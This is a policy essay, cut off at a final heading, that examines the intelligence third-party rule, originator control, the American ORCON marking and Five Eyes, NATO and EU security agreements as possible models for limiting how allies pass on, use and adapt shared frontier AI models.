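# The intelligence third-party rule and originator control as templates for restricting onward sharing of AI models

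## What do the third-party rule and originator control mean?

The third-party rule is a convention among intelligence services that a service receiving information from a foreign partner may not pass it to anyone else without that partner's consent. The general principle behind the rule is originator control, which means that whoever supplied the information still controls its further disclosure and use, even when someone else holds it.

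A similar problem now arises with artificial intelligence. A government that shares a frontier model (one of the most capable AI models at the time) with an ally may want a say in where the model goes next, how the ally alters it and what the ally does with it. One way to write such terms is a consent rule like those used for intelligence. Whether it could work depends on exactly what the rule gives the supplier of a secret, which is easier to see with a single document as an example.

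### A report goes from A to B

Suppose service A's informant inside a firm that sells explosives reports that a man has bought forty detonators. A passes this on in a written report to service B, a foreign partner, because the man lives in B's country. A month later the man moves to another country, and B wants to show the report to service C, which works there.

A is the originator, the body that supplied the information. B is the recipient, and anyone else, including C, is a third party. Giving C the report would be an onward transfer, and the rule requires B to get A's consent first.

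An originator need not be a single service. *Kontrolle der Tätigkeit der Nachrichtendienste ausgewählter Staaten in der Counter Terrorism Group* (2020), a paper by the German parliament's research service (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages), discusses the Counter Terrorism Group, an informal grouping of European domestic intelligence services. Germany's interior ministry has taken the view that control over a piece of the group's information lies with the service or state it came from, that several services or states can hold this control jointly, and that release in principle needs the agreement of every service in the group.

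The recipient also does not decide who counts as a third party. A German parliamentary committee of inquiry wanted to see lists of search terms that the National Security Agency, the US signals-intelligence service, had supplied to its German partner. The United States regarded the committee as a third party and did not consent. The Bundesverfassungsgericht (2016), Germany's constitutional court, held that the agency sharing the intelligence determines whom it considers a third party. On that reading, A could tell B that B's own parliament is a third party, just as C is. Some dispute this reading when the third party is a legislature, a court or an oversight body.

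The rule allows onward sharing if the originator consents. The German court called it a prohibition reserving consent, and added that the receiving state must make all reasonable efforts to obtain that consent. Canadian judges take a similar view. In the Federal Court's *Charkaoui (Re)* (2009), a case about a man whom Canada wanted to remove on security grounds, the government had decided not to ask its foreign partners for permission to disclose, arguing that even a request would make Canada look unreliable. The judge was unconvinced because the rule itself provides for asking. So B does not wrong A by asking whether it may show the report to C.

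A can also consent in advance, for instance by telling B that C may see anything about this particular man. Neither side then has to handle a separate request each time. The Canadian judge quoted an earlier appeal ruling in which the court expected that something like this would be needed, because there may be too much information for case-by-case requests to be practical.

Services usually write their conditions, called caveats, on the document itself. *Making International Intelligence Cooperation Accountable* (Born, Leigh and Wills, 2015), a guide written largely for overseers, reprints caveats that the Canadian Security Intelligence Service has used. One describes the document as "loaned to your agency/department in confidence". It forbids the recipient to reclassify the document or disseminate any part of it without the originator's consent, or to take any action that might jeopardise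 the sources. Another is a request not to use the information to support a detention or prosecution "without prior formal consultation". This is much weaker than requiring consent, because a partner that consults and then goes ahead anyway has complied with the wording.

A caveat is the sender's instruction. If A wants more, it can ask B for an assurance, a written commitment from B about what it will or will not do. Born and colleagues think assurances are the better safeguard, but they note that services hesitate to demand them often because doing so can look like distrust.

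### Disclosure, use and derivation

Besides showing the report to C, B could use it to have the man arrested. B could also mention the forty detonators in its own assessment of explosives smuggling in the region, and circulate that. A might want a say in all of this, which would involve three different powers: control over disclosure (who sees the information), use (what anyone does with it) and derivation (what anyone makes from it). Accounts of the third-party rule tend not to distinguish between them.

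All of the definitions cover disclosure. The Federal Court's covers little else, saying that the receiving agency may not disclose the source or content of the information without permission. Taken literally, that would let B arrest the man without asking A, as long as nobody learned why. The Bundesverfassungsgericht stated a wider rule in its order on the dispute over the search-term lists, under which the recipient needs consent both to disclose the information to third parties and to use it "for any other purpose". It said the originator remains "master" of the information after the transfer. Born and colleagues also include use in their definition.

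The wider version seems to describe better what services want, because using information can give away as much as disclosing it. If five people knew about the detonators and police arrive at the man's door a week after the sale, the firm's owners can work out that one of the five talked. B will then have exposed A's informant without showing anyone the report. This is presumably why caveats, as Born and colleagues describe them, generally bar the recipient from using the information in legal proceedings or for executive action such as arrests unless the sender expressly agrees. Germany uses what *Oversight of international intelligence cooperation*, a chapter in a 2017 study by the European Union's Fundamental Rights Agency, calls "appropriations clauses". These bar the foreign partner from using German data for any purpose other than the one for which Germany collected them, and require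 the partner's use to respect democratic principles.

Neither court mentions derivation, and with paper there is little need to. B's assessment contains A's fact about the detonators, so if B sends page three to C, it discloses A's information, which the ordinary ban on disclosure already covers. The Canadian caveat makes this clear by covering the document "in whole or in part". The American marking ORCON does too, since its full name is "dissemination and extraction of information controlled by originator", where extraction means taking material out of the marked document.

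But this only works while someone can recognise the original in what B has made. If B's assessment gives the number of detonators and the date of sale, A's officers will recognise their own report. If the assessment concludes only that smuggling in the region has grown, and A's report was one of thirty grounds for that conclusion, it is hard to say whether the assessment contains A's information. This is a minor problem with documents, but it could be the main difficulty with AI models, because nearly everything of interest that a recipient might do with a model involves making something new from it.

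### The rule, the principle and the American marking

The Fundamental Rights Agency's study, *Surveillance by intelligence services*, gives "originator control principle" as another name for the third-party rule, and Born and colleagues also treat the two as the same. This is harmless for most purposes, but the two differ in some cases.

The third-party rule applies between intelligence services of different states. Originator control can apply wherever one body supplies something to another and keeps a say over it, including between two agencies of the same government. ORCON is narrower than either, being the marking the United States uses to apply originator control to its classified intelligence documents. Under guidance from the ODNI, the office that heads the American intelligence agencies, an ORCON document may go to components authorised through pre-approval or a dissemination list,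 so the marking includes a form of standing consent.

If A were an American agency, an ORCON marking on the detonator report would govern how other American agencies handled it. B is a foreign service, so the third-party rule and whatever the two states have agreed would apply to it instead.

### What the rule is for

*Oversight of international intelligence cooperation* lists three purposes: protecting sources, reinforcing trust among partners, and stopping a piece of intelligence from circulating so often that its repetition is taken as proof that it is reliable.

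The obvious reason for the restriction is to protect sources. A has judged that B can keep its informant safe, but has made no such judgement about C. This is why the Federal Court's formulation covers the source of the information as well as its content. Born and colleagues add that services often want to hide that they share with a given partner at all, so even a carefully edited report could reveal more to C than A would like.

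Recipients accept the rule's limits on each report in order to receive more of them. A Canadian judgment that the Federal Court quotes with approval gives the rule's purpose as "to protect and promote the exchange of sensitive information". If A couldn't trust B to keep to the limits, A would give B less, or would strip out the details that made the report useful. The arrangement matters especially to Canada, which the court acknowledged is a net importer of intelligence.

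A less familiar danger is that a report can seem to confirm itself. Say an analyst at A puts the chance that the man is planning an attack at one in five, and judges the informant's story to be four times as likely if there is a plot as if there is none. The story moves the odds of a plot from 1:4 to 1:1, a probability of one half. Meanwhile, B has shown the report to C without asking A. C's officers, who do not know where the report began, tell A that they too have heard about a man with detonators. If A's analyst counts this as a separate account of the same quality, the odds rise to 4:1 and the probability to 80 per cent, even though both accounts come from the same informant. If B had asked for consent, A would have known that C held the report and would have recognised it when it came back.

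Born and colleagues add that the rule can also serve to keep information from a third party that would use it to violate human rights. If C tortures suspects, A has reason to object to B passing information to C, even if A's informant is safe and its partnership with B is good. A's concern is what the next holder will do, which is also the most likely reason to want to restrict the spread of a powerful AI model.

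### From a report to a model

Now let A give B a frontier model in place of the report. "Giving a model" can mean two quite different things.

Such a model consists essentially of its weights, the very large set of numbers that training produces. Anyone with the weights and suitable hardware can run the model without further help from the people who trained it. The weights are a computer file, which B can copy like any other. If A hands them over, B has a complete copy on its own premises, as it did with the report.

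The alternative is hosted access, in which the weights stay on the provider's machines and B's staff send requests over a network and get answers back. This is rather like A letting B's officers read the report in A's own building. The provider can record requests, refuse some of them, or close the account. The American restrictions on foreign access to AI models in 2026 are the nearest thing to a real case of a consent rule for AI. They concerned hosted access, so they are weaker evidence about the harder case of handing over weights than they may first appear.

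B will probably want to adapt the model, for example by fine-tuning it. Fine-tuning is further training that changes a model's weights and therefore its behaviour. *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance* (2026) describes one common aim of fine-tuning as task specialisation, in which developers refine a general model on examples of a particular task and accept that it may do worse on inputs far from that task. B might, for instance, train A's model on messages B has intercepted so that the model sorts them better. Other adaptations in the taxonomy target the model's refusals to carry out certain requests. A therefore cannot assume that limits it trained into the model will remain after B adapts it.

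Distillation, by contrast, does not require B to have the weights. B collects many outputs from A's model and trains a new model on them, so that the new model picks up some of the original's abilities. Hosted access therefore keeps the original file out of B's hands but does not by itself prevent B from training a new model on the outputs. A derived model is any model made from another, whether by fine-tuning, distillation, compression or merging with a further model.

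Finally, deployment means using a model for particular users and purposes. B might deploy A's model to translate documents for a few dozen analysts or to choose targets for its air force, and the weights could be identical in both cases.

The three powers apply to AI models with little change. Disclosure covers whether B may pass the weights to C, use covers how B may deploy the model, and derivation covers what B may build from it and whether the result is still subject to A's consent. Under hosted access, A or its developer runs the machines and can directly enforce many of these limits. Once B has the weights, A has to rely on B to ask permission, as it did with the detonator report.

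## What do the intelligence agreements between states say?

The oldest of these agreements goes further than the third-party rule. Britain and the United States signed it on 5 March 1946 (NSA, *UKUSA Agreement Release*) to share communications intelligence, which is information gained by intercepting other countries' messages. They later extended it to Canada, Australia and New Zealand, and the five countries' alliance is now known as the Five Eyes. The British copy (The National Archives, *British-US Communication Intelligence Agreement*, 1946) became available to readers only in June 2010.

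### The 1946 agreement

Britain and the United States approved a draft agreement on 1 November 1945, now public as NSA's *British-U.S. Communication Intelligence Agreement* (1945). Under it, each would give the other everything it intercepted, deciphered or translated, and could hold back a product only if the other agreed. In return, both accepted that the agreement ruled out "action with third parties on any subject" to do with communications intelligence unless they had first agreed on it.

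Suppose Britain deciphers a telegram on its own and wants to show it to France. The third-party rule would let Britain do so without permission because Britain is the originator, but the 1946 terms require American agreement. Each partner can therefore veto the other's dealings with outsiders, even when the material is the other's own. If the Americans agree, Britain may approach France however it likes without revealing its exact channels, but it must share the results with Washington.

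The two governments did not insist on this everywhere. Under a 1948 policy on classified military information, which the U.S. State Department has published, each needed the other's consent to release information that came from the other or from both, but could give information of purely its own origin to any foreign nation. The policy also gave Britain and Canada standing consent to exchange classified military information without asking Washington first.

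The 1945 draft defines third parties as "all individuals or authorities other than those of the United States", the British Empire and the Dominions (self-governing countries such as Canada and Australia). Read literally, this definition excludes Congress, Parliament and the courts of both countries, since each is an authority of one of the partners. The draft deals with domestic recipients separately. The American board that ran communications intelligence approved American recipients, its London counterpart approved British ones, and both had to approve any third party. So if Britain supplied a deciphered telegram, the American board decided who in Washington saw it, subject to security regulations that the two boards wrote together. The United States later applied the term more broadly when it treated the German parliamentary committee as a third party.

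The Dominions were neither parties to the agreement nor third parties. Washington could deal with Australia only through London or with London's approval, but it needed only to obtain London's views before completing an arrangement with Canada. Any Dominion that took part had to accept the terms on third parties, dissemination and commercial use, so the restrictions still applied to intelligence shared with it.

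Later papers, declassified as NSA's *UKUSA Agreement* (1955), contain a rule closer to ordinary originator control. Neither the United States nor Britain would pass the other's items to Canada, Australia or New Zealand without the other's consent, "except as may be agreed from time to time". Britain had obtained formal assurances from all three that they would keep to the terms. The three could keep collaborating with Britain only if they followed its handling regulations, and this threat of exclusion is the closest thing to a sanction in these papers.

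The agreement also limited use, though less broadly than later texts do. Neither partner could give the intelligence to anyone, "governmental or otherwise", who would exploit it commercially, unless the other consented in each instance. The agreement had no separate clause on contractors. A British or American firm was not a third party under the definition, so it seems its own country's board could approve it as a recipient as long as it did not exploit the material for profit. Security regulations of February 1946, released as NSA's *Appendix A to British-U.S. C.I. Agreement* (1946), also restricted the action recipients could take based on the intelligence.

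Under the draft, if one partner broke the terms, the other could end the whole agreement by giving notice. The draft provides for no arbitrator or penalty, and it contains nothing about returning or destroying material already exchanged.

A 1955 dispute gives some idea of how binding the partners thought these agreements were. It concerned a British proposal related to NATO's command of forces in Europe and, as far as the released minutes show, did not involve onward sharing. The minutes of USCIB (1955), the American board under its later name, record the acting chairman pointing out that the British could go ahead on their own if they chose. NSA's director wanted to remind London of what he called the agreement's "moral, if not legal, prohibition" on acting alone. The other members did not support him, and the board decided instead to ask London to explain its legal reasoning.

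### The 1961 General Security Agreement

The 1961 General Security Agreement covers classified information generally, as long as one government gives it to the other through official channels. The State Department released the agreement after the British campaign group Privacy International and a Yale Law School clinic sued in 2017 for records on the Five Eyes. Privacy International's *Newly Disclosed Documents on the Five Eyes Alliance* (2018) prints two versions of the agreement's third-party rule, one from the letters in which the governments accepted it and one from an annex on security procedures.

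In the letters, the recipient promises not to release the information "to a third Government without the approval of the releasing Government", while the annex requires "prior consent". Both also forbid the recipient to use the information for any purpose other than the one it was given for. Privacy International considers the letters' version less stringent, but the practical difference looks small, since approval after the release would leave the supplier little control. In the letters, the recipient also promises to protect the information to substantially the same degree as the supplier does, and to respect patents, copyrights and trade secrets. The promise about intellectual property had little bearing on most intelligence reports, but it would matter for an AI model, whose weights are usually a company's trade secret.

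An earlier undertaking by the US Chiefs of Staff also paired a consent rule with a limit on purpose. According to an American army circular of October 1948, released as NSA's *United States – United Kingdom Security Agreement* (1948), they had agreed not to disclose British military information to a third nation without British consent, and not to exploit it for production except for military purposes.

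A purpose limit restricts the recipient more when the supplier describes the purpose narrowly. If service A gives B the report on the forty detonators "to locate this man", B needs permission to use it in a study of smuggling. If A writes "for counter-terrorism" instead, the limit rules out almost nothing that B was likely to do with the report.

The 1961 wording places limits on release to a third *government*. On an ordinary reading, that term does not include a court, a parliamentary committee or a company in the recipient's own country. Privacy International reports that governments have nevertheless read the rule as covering oversight bodies. It suggests that future agreements could expressly let overseers in both countries review shared information.

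An Industrial Security Annex applies to companies and governs contracts involving either country's classified information. Such material normally moves only between government representatives, but the United States may send it directly to a firm in America under British ownership, control or influence. Britain may do the same for firms in Britain under American ownership, control or influence. The firm needs a reciprocal security clearance, and the supplying government must have determined that its disclosure policy allows the release. Firms under the ownership, control or influence of a third country are ineligible unless the supplying government makes an exception.

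A British contractor could therefore lose its eligibility if investors from a third country bought it, even if it had shared no documents. This is sensible, because the buyer might gain access through the company. But the annex does not limit the kinds of information that contractors may receive, and Privacy International found no criteria in it for which intelligence activities governments may outsource. A later American note, published by the UK government, confirms that employees with British clearances may have access to American classified defence articles, including technical data, in accordance with the agreement.

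### NATO and the European Union

NATO members share secrets under the 1997 Agreement between the Parties to the North Atlantic Treaty for the Security of Information. It covers classified information that NATO produces, that a member submits to NATO, or that one member gives another in support of a NATO programme, project or contract. Members may not disclose this information outside the alliance without the originator's consent. They may use it only for the purposes of the North Atlantic Treaty and of decisions made under it. This limit is much looser than one that sets a purpose for each document.

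The treaty's consent clause applies only to sharing outside the alliance. If Germany holds an American document within NATO, the clause does not require it to ask Washington before showing the document to Poland. Other limits may still prevent this, such as a marking on the document or the requirement that the reader needs the information for their work.

Under NATO's security policy (C-M(2002)49, revised in 2020), the North Atlantic Council, on which every member sits, has final authority over releasing information to outsiders. The Council can delegate this authority to committees, but the originator must consent in either case. The policy's industrial security rules cover contractors, and members must report compromises of NATO information.

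The European Union's rules define the originator in more detail. Under the security rules adopted in 2013 by the Council of the EU, where member governments meet, the originator is the state or body under whose authority the information was created or entered the EU's structures. The Council decides case by case whether to release its own classified information to a non-EU state or an international organisation. For anyone else's information, its secretariat must first seek the originator's written consent, and if the originator can't be identified, the Council takes over that role. Lowering a document's classification also requires the originator's written consent. Firms that handle material above the lowest level of classification generally need a security clearance for their premises and staff.

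Those rules bind the Council and its secretariat. The member states concluded a separate agreement in 2011 to govern their own conduct. It restricts use to the purposes set by the originator and requires the originator's written consent before disclosure to non-EU states or international organisations. It also requires each state to respect originator consent in accordance with its own constitution and laws, which gives national courts and parliaments room to intervene that the 1961 letters do not.

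EU law also lets the originator block public access to some documents. Regulation 1049/2001, which governs access to the documents of the Parliament, the Council and the Commission, defines "sensitive documents" as those classified as confidential or higher to protect essential interests in areas such as public security and defence. The institutions may release these documents, or even list them in the public register, only if the originator consents. For other documents that came from outside the institutions, the institution generally has to consult the author but makes the decision itself.

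| | Third party | Limit on use | Contractors | Who consents | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1946 agreement** | Anyone outside the US, the British Empire and the Dominions | No commercial exploitation without consent; limits on action | No separate clause | Both partners, whoever produced the material | Ending the agreement on notice |
| **1961 agreement** | A third government | Only the purpose given | Yes, in a separate annex | The government that supplied the information | None in the published passages |
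| **NATO** | Anyone outside NATO | Only the alliance's purposes | Yes | The originator, with the Council deciding on release | Reporting of compromises; no court |
| **EU** | Non-EU states and international organisations; for sensitive documents, also the public | Between member states, only the originator's purposes | Yes | The originator, or the Council if nobody can identify one | Discipline for staff; consultation between states; EU courts if an institution refuses access |

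### What legal force do these texts have?

The NATO agreement of 1997 is a treaty, so a member that leaks another's document breaks international law, even though the treaty sets up no tribunal to hear the complaint. A member can leave on a year's notice but remains bound by the obligations it has already taken on. This matters because a partner that leaves an arrangement usually still has the files.

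The status of the British-American texts is less clear. The two intelligence boards made the 1946 agreement in their own names. Officials of NSA and its British counterpart, GCHQ, informally agreed a revision in 1956. In papers NSA has released, they noted that the new opening would commit the two countries "as a whole", which suggests they thought the original might not. The revision also allowed the partners to reveal the agreement's existence to outsiders if both agreed. The 1945 draft had forbidden this altogether.

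The 1961 agreement looks more like a binding commitment between governments, since the British ambassador and the American secretary of state accepted it in an exchange of letters. Privacy International classes it as a sole executive agreement, which a president makes under constitutional authority without Congress. American law requires the State Department to publish international agreements unless the president thinks this would harm national security, yet neither government appears to have published this one. The department may not have regarded it as binding in 1961, when it had no set criteria for what counted as a binding agreement. Privacy International finds this explanation weak because the agreement still seems to be in force, and the department has published at least one comparable text, a 1998 extension of the agreement on Pine Gap, a joint intelligence base in Australia.

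The two governments treat the 1961 agreement as current. In a published defence memorandum, *Treaties and Other International Acts Series 09-312*, they recognise it "as amended", including a security implementing arrangement of January 2003.

Only the EU's rules give an outsider much chance of a hearing. If an EU institution refuses someone a document, that person can challenge the refusal in the EU's courts. This does not help an originator whose partner has passed on its secret.

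### How much is secret?

The public can read the 1961 agreement only in its original form. Privacy International found references to amendments from 1983 and 1984 and to the 2003 arrangement, but not their wording, so nobody outside government can be sure that the third-party clause still reads as it did. Governments can publish agreements of this type, as the UK government did with its equivalent with Spain, the *General Security Agreement* (2010).

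Less is known about the Five Eyes. NSA released the 1946 agreement in 2010 and described it as still the "foundation" of British-American cooperation in signals intelligence. By 2018, the lawsuit had produced appendices from as late as 1961 but not the current agreement. Privacy International had already asked four American agencies for the records, and all four withheld them. It also took Britain to the European Court of Human Rights over a similar refusal, and that case has since closed.

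The public documents do not show whether the partners have since added standing consents that make most requests unnecessary, or limits on use that the 1946 terms lacked. They also do not show whether the partners have dropped the mutual veto, which would leave each of the five free to share its own intelligence with anyone it chooses.

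## How does the American originator-control marking work?

The agreements between states establish who must consent to onward sharing, but the public texts contain little about how a recipient requests consent or how soon it gets an answer. The United States has published those details for its own agencies in ODNI's *Application of Dissemination Controls* (Intelligence Community Policy Guidance 710.1), which covers ORCON from the decision to mark a document to an appeal against a refusal.

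Suppose the CIA wrote the report on the forty detonators, marked it ORCON and sent it to the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), part of the Department of Defense. A DIA analyst suspects that the man will ship the detonators by sea and wants Customs and Border Protection to have the report.

### Who may apply the marking?

Any American intelligence agency may mark its own classified intelligence ORCON if it meets at least one of six criteria. The CIA's report could identify an informant, whom the explosives firm could then silence, so it would qualify if its classification level and other controls would not protect him well enough. Other criteria cover assessments of weaknesses in cybersecurity or in defences against spies; information meant for investigations, operations or legal action; and secrets whose leak could prompt a foreign government to start looking for spies.

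An agency may also have to use ORCON because a foreign partner made it a condition of supplying the information. The marking can then bind other American agencies that made no promise to that partner. ODNI wants negotiators to agree to such conditions as rarely as possible.

The CIA must decide case by case, and may not use ORCON where another marking would give reasonable protection.

### Who can read the report without a new request?

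The CIA sends the report with a dissemination list. If DIA is on the list, the analyst may share the report throughout DIA, with the headquarters that directs DIA, and with officials who directly support the Secretary of Defense. DIA may also share it with parts of the Defense Department that work on DIA's behalf, and with their immediate customers in the department. One listed recipient can therefore include many people. But the border agency belongs to another department, so DIA must ask the CIA before sharing the report with it.

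The CIA could have avoided the request by giving the border agency standing consent, which is called pre-approval in the American system. Pre-approval can cover a particular user, a group of users or a type of use. ODNI tells originators to consult likely readers beforehand, including the offices that supply congressional oversight committees, and to pre-approve as much as security allows.

Under a variant of the marking, ORCON-USGOV, the originator approves broad sharing in advance. According to ODNI's *Intelligence Community Markings System Register and Manual* (2016), recipients may pass this material to any executive branch department or agency and use it in finished analysis for the congressional intelligence committees.

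A third form of standing consent applies to shared online workspaces. A senior ODNI official can designate a workspace for a region or topic after consulting the agencies, and this consultation counts as the originators' advance approval. Authorised recipients in the workspace may then post relevant ORCON material, but participants may not share it with outsiders who lack authorisation.

ORCON controls use as well as disclosure. Recipients who have permission to read ORCON information still need the originator's agreement before they take any investigative, operational or legal action based on it. The border agency, for example, would need the CIA's agreement to search a shipping container because of the CIA's report.

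### How does a recipient ask?

On the CIA's electronic form, DIA must explain why the border agency needs the report for its work and list every proposed use and every proposed recipient, by agency. Readers outside the intelligence agencies are eligible if they have a clearance, have signed a nondisclosure agreement and need to know the information. If the border agency gets the report, it must ask the CIA before passing it on.

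The CIA has three days to review the request. It must then give its decision or justify taking longer, and the extended period should generally not exceed seven days. It must answer within 24 hours if someone needs to act at once, for instance to make an arrest, or if the request is an urgent one on behalf of a congressional oversight committee. The guidance does not treat silence as consent, so an originator can still delay sharing by responding slowly.

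ODNI's test for these decisions has the originator weigh the benefits of providing the content against the risks of denying the request, but both are reasons to say yes. The drafters presumably also meant to include the risks of providing the content, though the omission is consistent with the rest of the guidance, which encourages sharing.

The originator must give written reasons for any full or partial refusal. Its control is not final, because DIA can ultimately appeal to the Director of National Intelligence (DNI). Two sovereign states have no common superior, so a foreign partner that gets an unreasonable refusal can only argue or retaliate.

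DIA must also record any further sharing and send figures to the CIA and the DNI every year. The originator can use these figures to see how widely its information has been shared, provided the recipient keeps honest records.

### What happens when someone copies the text?

Suppose the DIA analyst copies two sentences from the CIA's report into a long study of explosives smuggling. The analyst can write the study without the CIA's permission, but needs it to share the study with anyone who couldn't already receive the report.

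American agencies mark each paragraph separately. The paragraph with the CIA's sentences is marked "OC", and "ORCON" appears in the banner at the top of the study, because a document takes the strictest marking of any of its parts. If the analyst puts ordinary classified material in the same paragraph, readers must treat that material as ORCON too. ODNI's *Classification Management and Control Markings System* (2013) therefore tells writers to keep the two apart where possible. It also requires information to keep its control markings in any new format or medium unless the originator agrees otherwise.

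One remedy is to write the substance separately from the details that would expose the source. American agencies call the shareable part a tearline, and originators who use ORCON must provide one or edit the text in a similar way. A tearline on the detonator report might warn of a possible shipment without mentioning the firm or the number forty, and that might be enough for the border agency to do its job.

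### Which markings deal with foreign recipients?

ORCON applies whether the next reader is American or foreign, while other markings deal specifically with foreigners. NOFORN bars release to foreign governments, organisations and individuals unless the originator permits it. REL TO names the countries that may have the information, so a report marked "REL TO USA, GBR" may go to Britain but is treated as NOFORN for all other foreign recipients. Britain needs permission to pass it to another country.

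RELIDO lets a senior disclosure official decide on foreign release without consulting the originator. ODNI's manual forbids agencies to combine it with ORCON, presumably because ORCON reserves that decision for the originator. DISPLAY ONLY lets listed countries see the material without keeping a copy, which makes it the nearest equivalent among document markings to hosted access to an AI model.

Agencies can combine ORCON with NOFORN, in which case American readers beyond the authorised recipients still need approval. They can also combine ORCON with REL TO. If the CIA sends Britain the detonator report marked ORCON and REL TO, it has already agreed that Britain may have the report, but Britain must ask before sharing it beyond the original distribution list.

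### What if there is no time to ask?

The ordinary procedure is too slow if someone needs the information within eight hours to stop an imminent threat to life or defend the country. In such an emergency, Executive Order 13526 lets the head of an agency or a delegate disclose classified information, even to people who are not normally eligible to receive it. An ORCON marking does not prevent this, but the agency must promptly tell the originator.

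ODNI's *Criteria and Conditions for Emergency Foreign Disclosure and Release* (guidance 403.3) applies the exception to foreign recipients. If DIA learns that the man will use the detonators on a Spanish ferry tonight, the head of DIA may authorise a warning to Spain despite any dissemination marking, provided the normal procedure would probably take too long. The emergency can involve danger to American or allied lives, to critical infrastructure, or to a joint operation vital to American interests. Planning for something not expected within 24 hours does not qualify.

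DIA should still make every attempt to consult the CIA first. It must give Spain only as much information as the purpose requires, disguise the source where practical, and obtain assurances that Spain will not pass the information on or misuse it. DIA must then report the disclosure to the CIA within 24 hours, or as soon as the emergency permits, and in any case within 30 days. In the report, it must explain what it disclosed, to whom and how, why the threat counted as imminent, and how Spain is protecting the information.

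The guidance excludes some material, such as nuclear weapons data and certain intelligence gathered under surveillance warrants. It does not list intelligence from foreign partners as excluded, but an agreement with the partner might still forbid disclosing it.

Originators can probably tolerate this exception because a warning about tonight's ferry loses most of its value by tomorrow. But model weights handed over in an emergency would be just as useful to the recipient a month later.

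### The third-agency rule and its reversal

ORCON matters so much because American agencies may now pass on most unmarked intelligence without asking the agency that produced it. For decades they needed that agency's consent. A notice that the CIA (1966) drafted for its staff set out this "Third Agency Rule", a domestic counterpart of the third-party rule. It quoted a 1953 executive order that barred a department from sending another department's classified defence information to outsiders without consent. Even then, the intelligence agencies had given one another some advance consent, to help the offices that wrote finished intelligence.

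Executive Order 13526 reversed the default, so an agency may now pass another agency's classified information to a third American agency if the recipients meet the usual conditions for access, unless the originator has marked it as needing permission. A State Department regulation, reprinted in FindLaw's *Sharing other-agency classified information*, describes the change and adds that eligible recipients include cleared state, local, tribal and private bodies. If the CIA leaves its report unmarked, for example, DIA could give it to a cleared company without the CIA's knowledge. An agency may also give another's information to a foreign government if the originator consents, or if a statute, a presidential direction or directives under the order authorise it.

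The new default covers intelligence created on or after 28 June 2010. Unmarked documents from before that date still need the originator's consent, with limited exceptions. ISOO, the office that oversees American classification, confirmed in *Reforming the "Court of Last Resort" for Declassification Decisions* (2026) that the order still defines the rules.

Before the reversal, a CIA officer who forgot to mark a report still kept control of it. Now the officer loses control, which is a reason to mark more documents when in doubt. This cannot be the original cause of overuse, because complaints about overuse began in the marking's first month.

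### Do agencies overuse it?

ORCON came into use on 5 October 1975. By 30 October, DIA had cabled to ask for authority to send intelligence based mainly on ORCON sources to senior defence officials and commanders without a separate request each time. The United States Intelligence Board's *DCID 1/7, ORCON Control Marking* (1975) records complaints that American commanders in Europe were not getting the intelligence they needed. According to a memorandum drafted for the agency heads, the wide use of ORCON "was not anticipated", because its designers had intended a very restrictive marking. Under the memorandum, the agencies would be asked to review their own use, and a committee would monitor the marking until mid-December.

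One fix came within weeks, when a CIA office gave DIA standing permission on 24 October to send the office's *Weekly Review* to everyone on an existing defence distribution list. The office still defended the marking because the publication contained sensitive intelligence and could spread too widely, especially overseas.

A staff summary in the file reports that the complainants blamed middle managers for overusing ORCON. It adds that the CIA directorate responsible for human sources would probably oppose discouraging the marking's use on widely distributed documents. The people who choose the marking have little reason to use it sparingly, because their office suffers if one of its sources is exposed but may never find out if a commander in Europe misses a report.

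Pressure to share intelligence grew after the attacks of September 2001, and Executive Order 13356 called for agencies to share terrorism information without needing the originator's consent. *Taking More Counterterrorism Reporting Out of ORCON Channels* (2006), an article in the NSA's internal newsletter SIDtoday, describes the agency's response. A recent review had found the number of NSA reports marked ORCON "excessive", and the marking often broke the rules then in force. Staff worked with analysts to use it less, and dissemination of counterterrorism reports outside ORCON channels rose by 75 per cent. NSA then planned to make offices justify any lines of reporting they wanted to keep under ORCON.

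The rise suggests that much of the marking on counterterrorism reports had been unnecessary, or at least that NSA's managers came to think so. It is a weak measure of how much sharing ORCON had prevented, partly because the article gives no starting figure. If one report in ten had been outside ORCON channels, a 75 per cent rise would still leave more than eight in ten inside, assuming the total stayed the same. The article also came from the office that ran the effort, and it does not cover whether any source was harmed or any reader made good use of the extra reports.

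The duties in guidance 710.1 to pre-approve readers, answer within days and give reasons for refusals look like responses to these old complaints. A consent rule for AI models would create the same incentives, since an originator that can veto every request without consequences for itself will probably veto too many.

### Can a computer enforce ORCON?

On paper documents, ORCON depends on readers obeying the marking. American agencies have also tried to make their computers enforce it. ODNI's *ORCON Need-To-Know Access* is a technical specification that describes how a system compares data attached to a document with data about the person or program requesting it, then grants or denies access. It is meant to replace local interpretations of the policy, which had led different systems to make different decisions.

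The two usual ways of controlling access to computer files do not fit ORCON. Richard Graubart of the MITRE Corporation, an American research organisation, made this point in his 1989 paper "On the Need for a Third Form of Access Control", published in the National Computer Security Center's *Twelfth Annual National Computer Security Conference*. Park and Sandhu (2002) explain what each of the two lacks in *Originator Control in Usage Control*.

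Under discretionary access control, the owner of a file decides who can open it. This works until DIA copies the CIA's report, because DIA owns the copy and can often set new permissions on it. Under mandatory access control, the system applies fixed rules to everyone, such as letting anyone with a Secret clearance read Secret files. These restrictions carry over to copies, but the CIA cannot use them to admit DIA and exclude the border agency if both have the same clearance.

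ORCON needs the flexibility of the first system and the persistence of the second. The CIA alone decides who may read its report. If anyone copies some or all of the report into a new file, only people who could already read the report may read that file, unless the CIA agrees to let others read it. Park and Sandhu therefore distinguish a file's owner from its originator. The DIA analyst owns the smuggling study, but the CIA is still the originator of the sentences copied into it.

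Early designs enforced this with a central authority that checked each request against a list that recipients could not change. These designs worked only inside a single controlled network. Once DIA moved the report to a computer outside that network, the central authority could no longer control access to it.

Park and Sandhu propose sending the restrictions with the file. The CIA would encrypt the report so that it opens only in a special program on the recipient's computer, and only with a licence. The licence is a digitally signed certificate listing what its holder may do. DIA could then send the encrypted file to anyone, since nobody could read it without their own licence.

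The border agency could get its licence in several ways. The CIA might give DIA a licence that includes the power to issue others to recipients the CIA has defined in advance. It might instead give DIA a "license-granting ticket", which lets DIA consider each request on its merits while the CIA monitors the distribution. If the CIA wants to decide for itself, DIA can give the border agency a "license-requesting ticket" to present to the CIA. The first two are standing consent, while the third works like an ordinary ORCON request.

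All of this depends on the program that opens the file, which runs on the recipient's own computer. Park and Sandhu acknowledge that it is hard to build a program that stays trustworthy when the computer's owner wants to defeat it. Even a perfect program would not stop an analyst from reading the report on the screen and retyping it.

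## What makes states keep to the rule, and how often is it broken?

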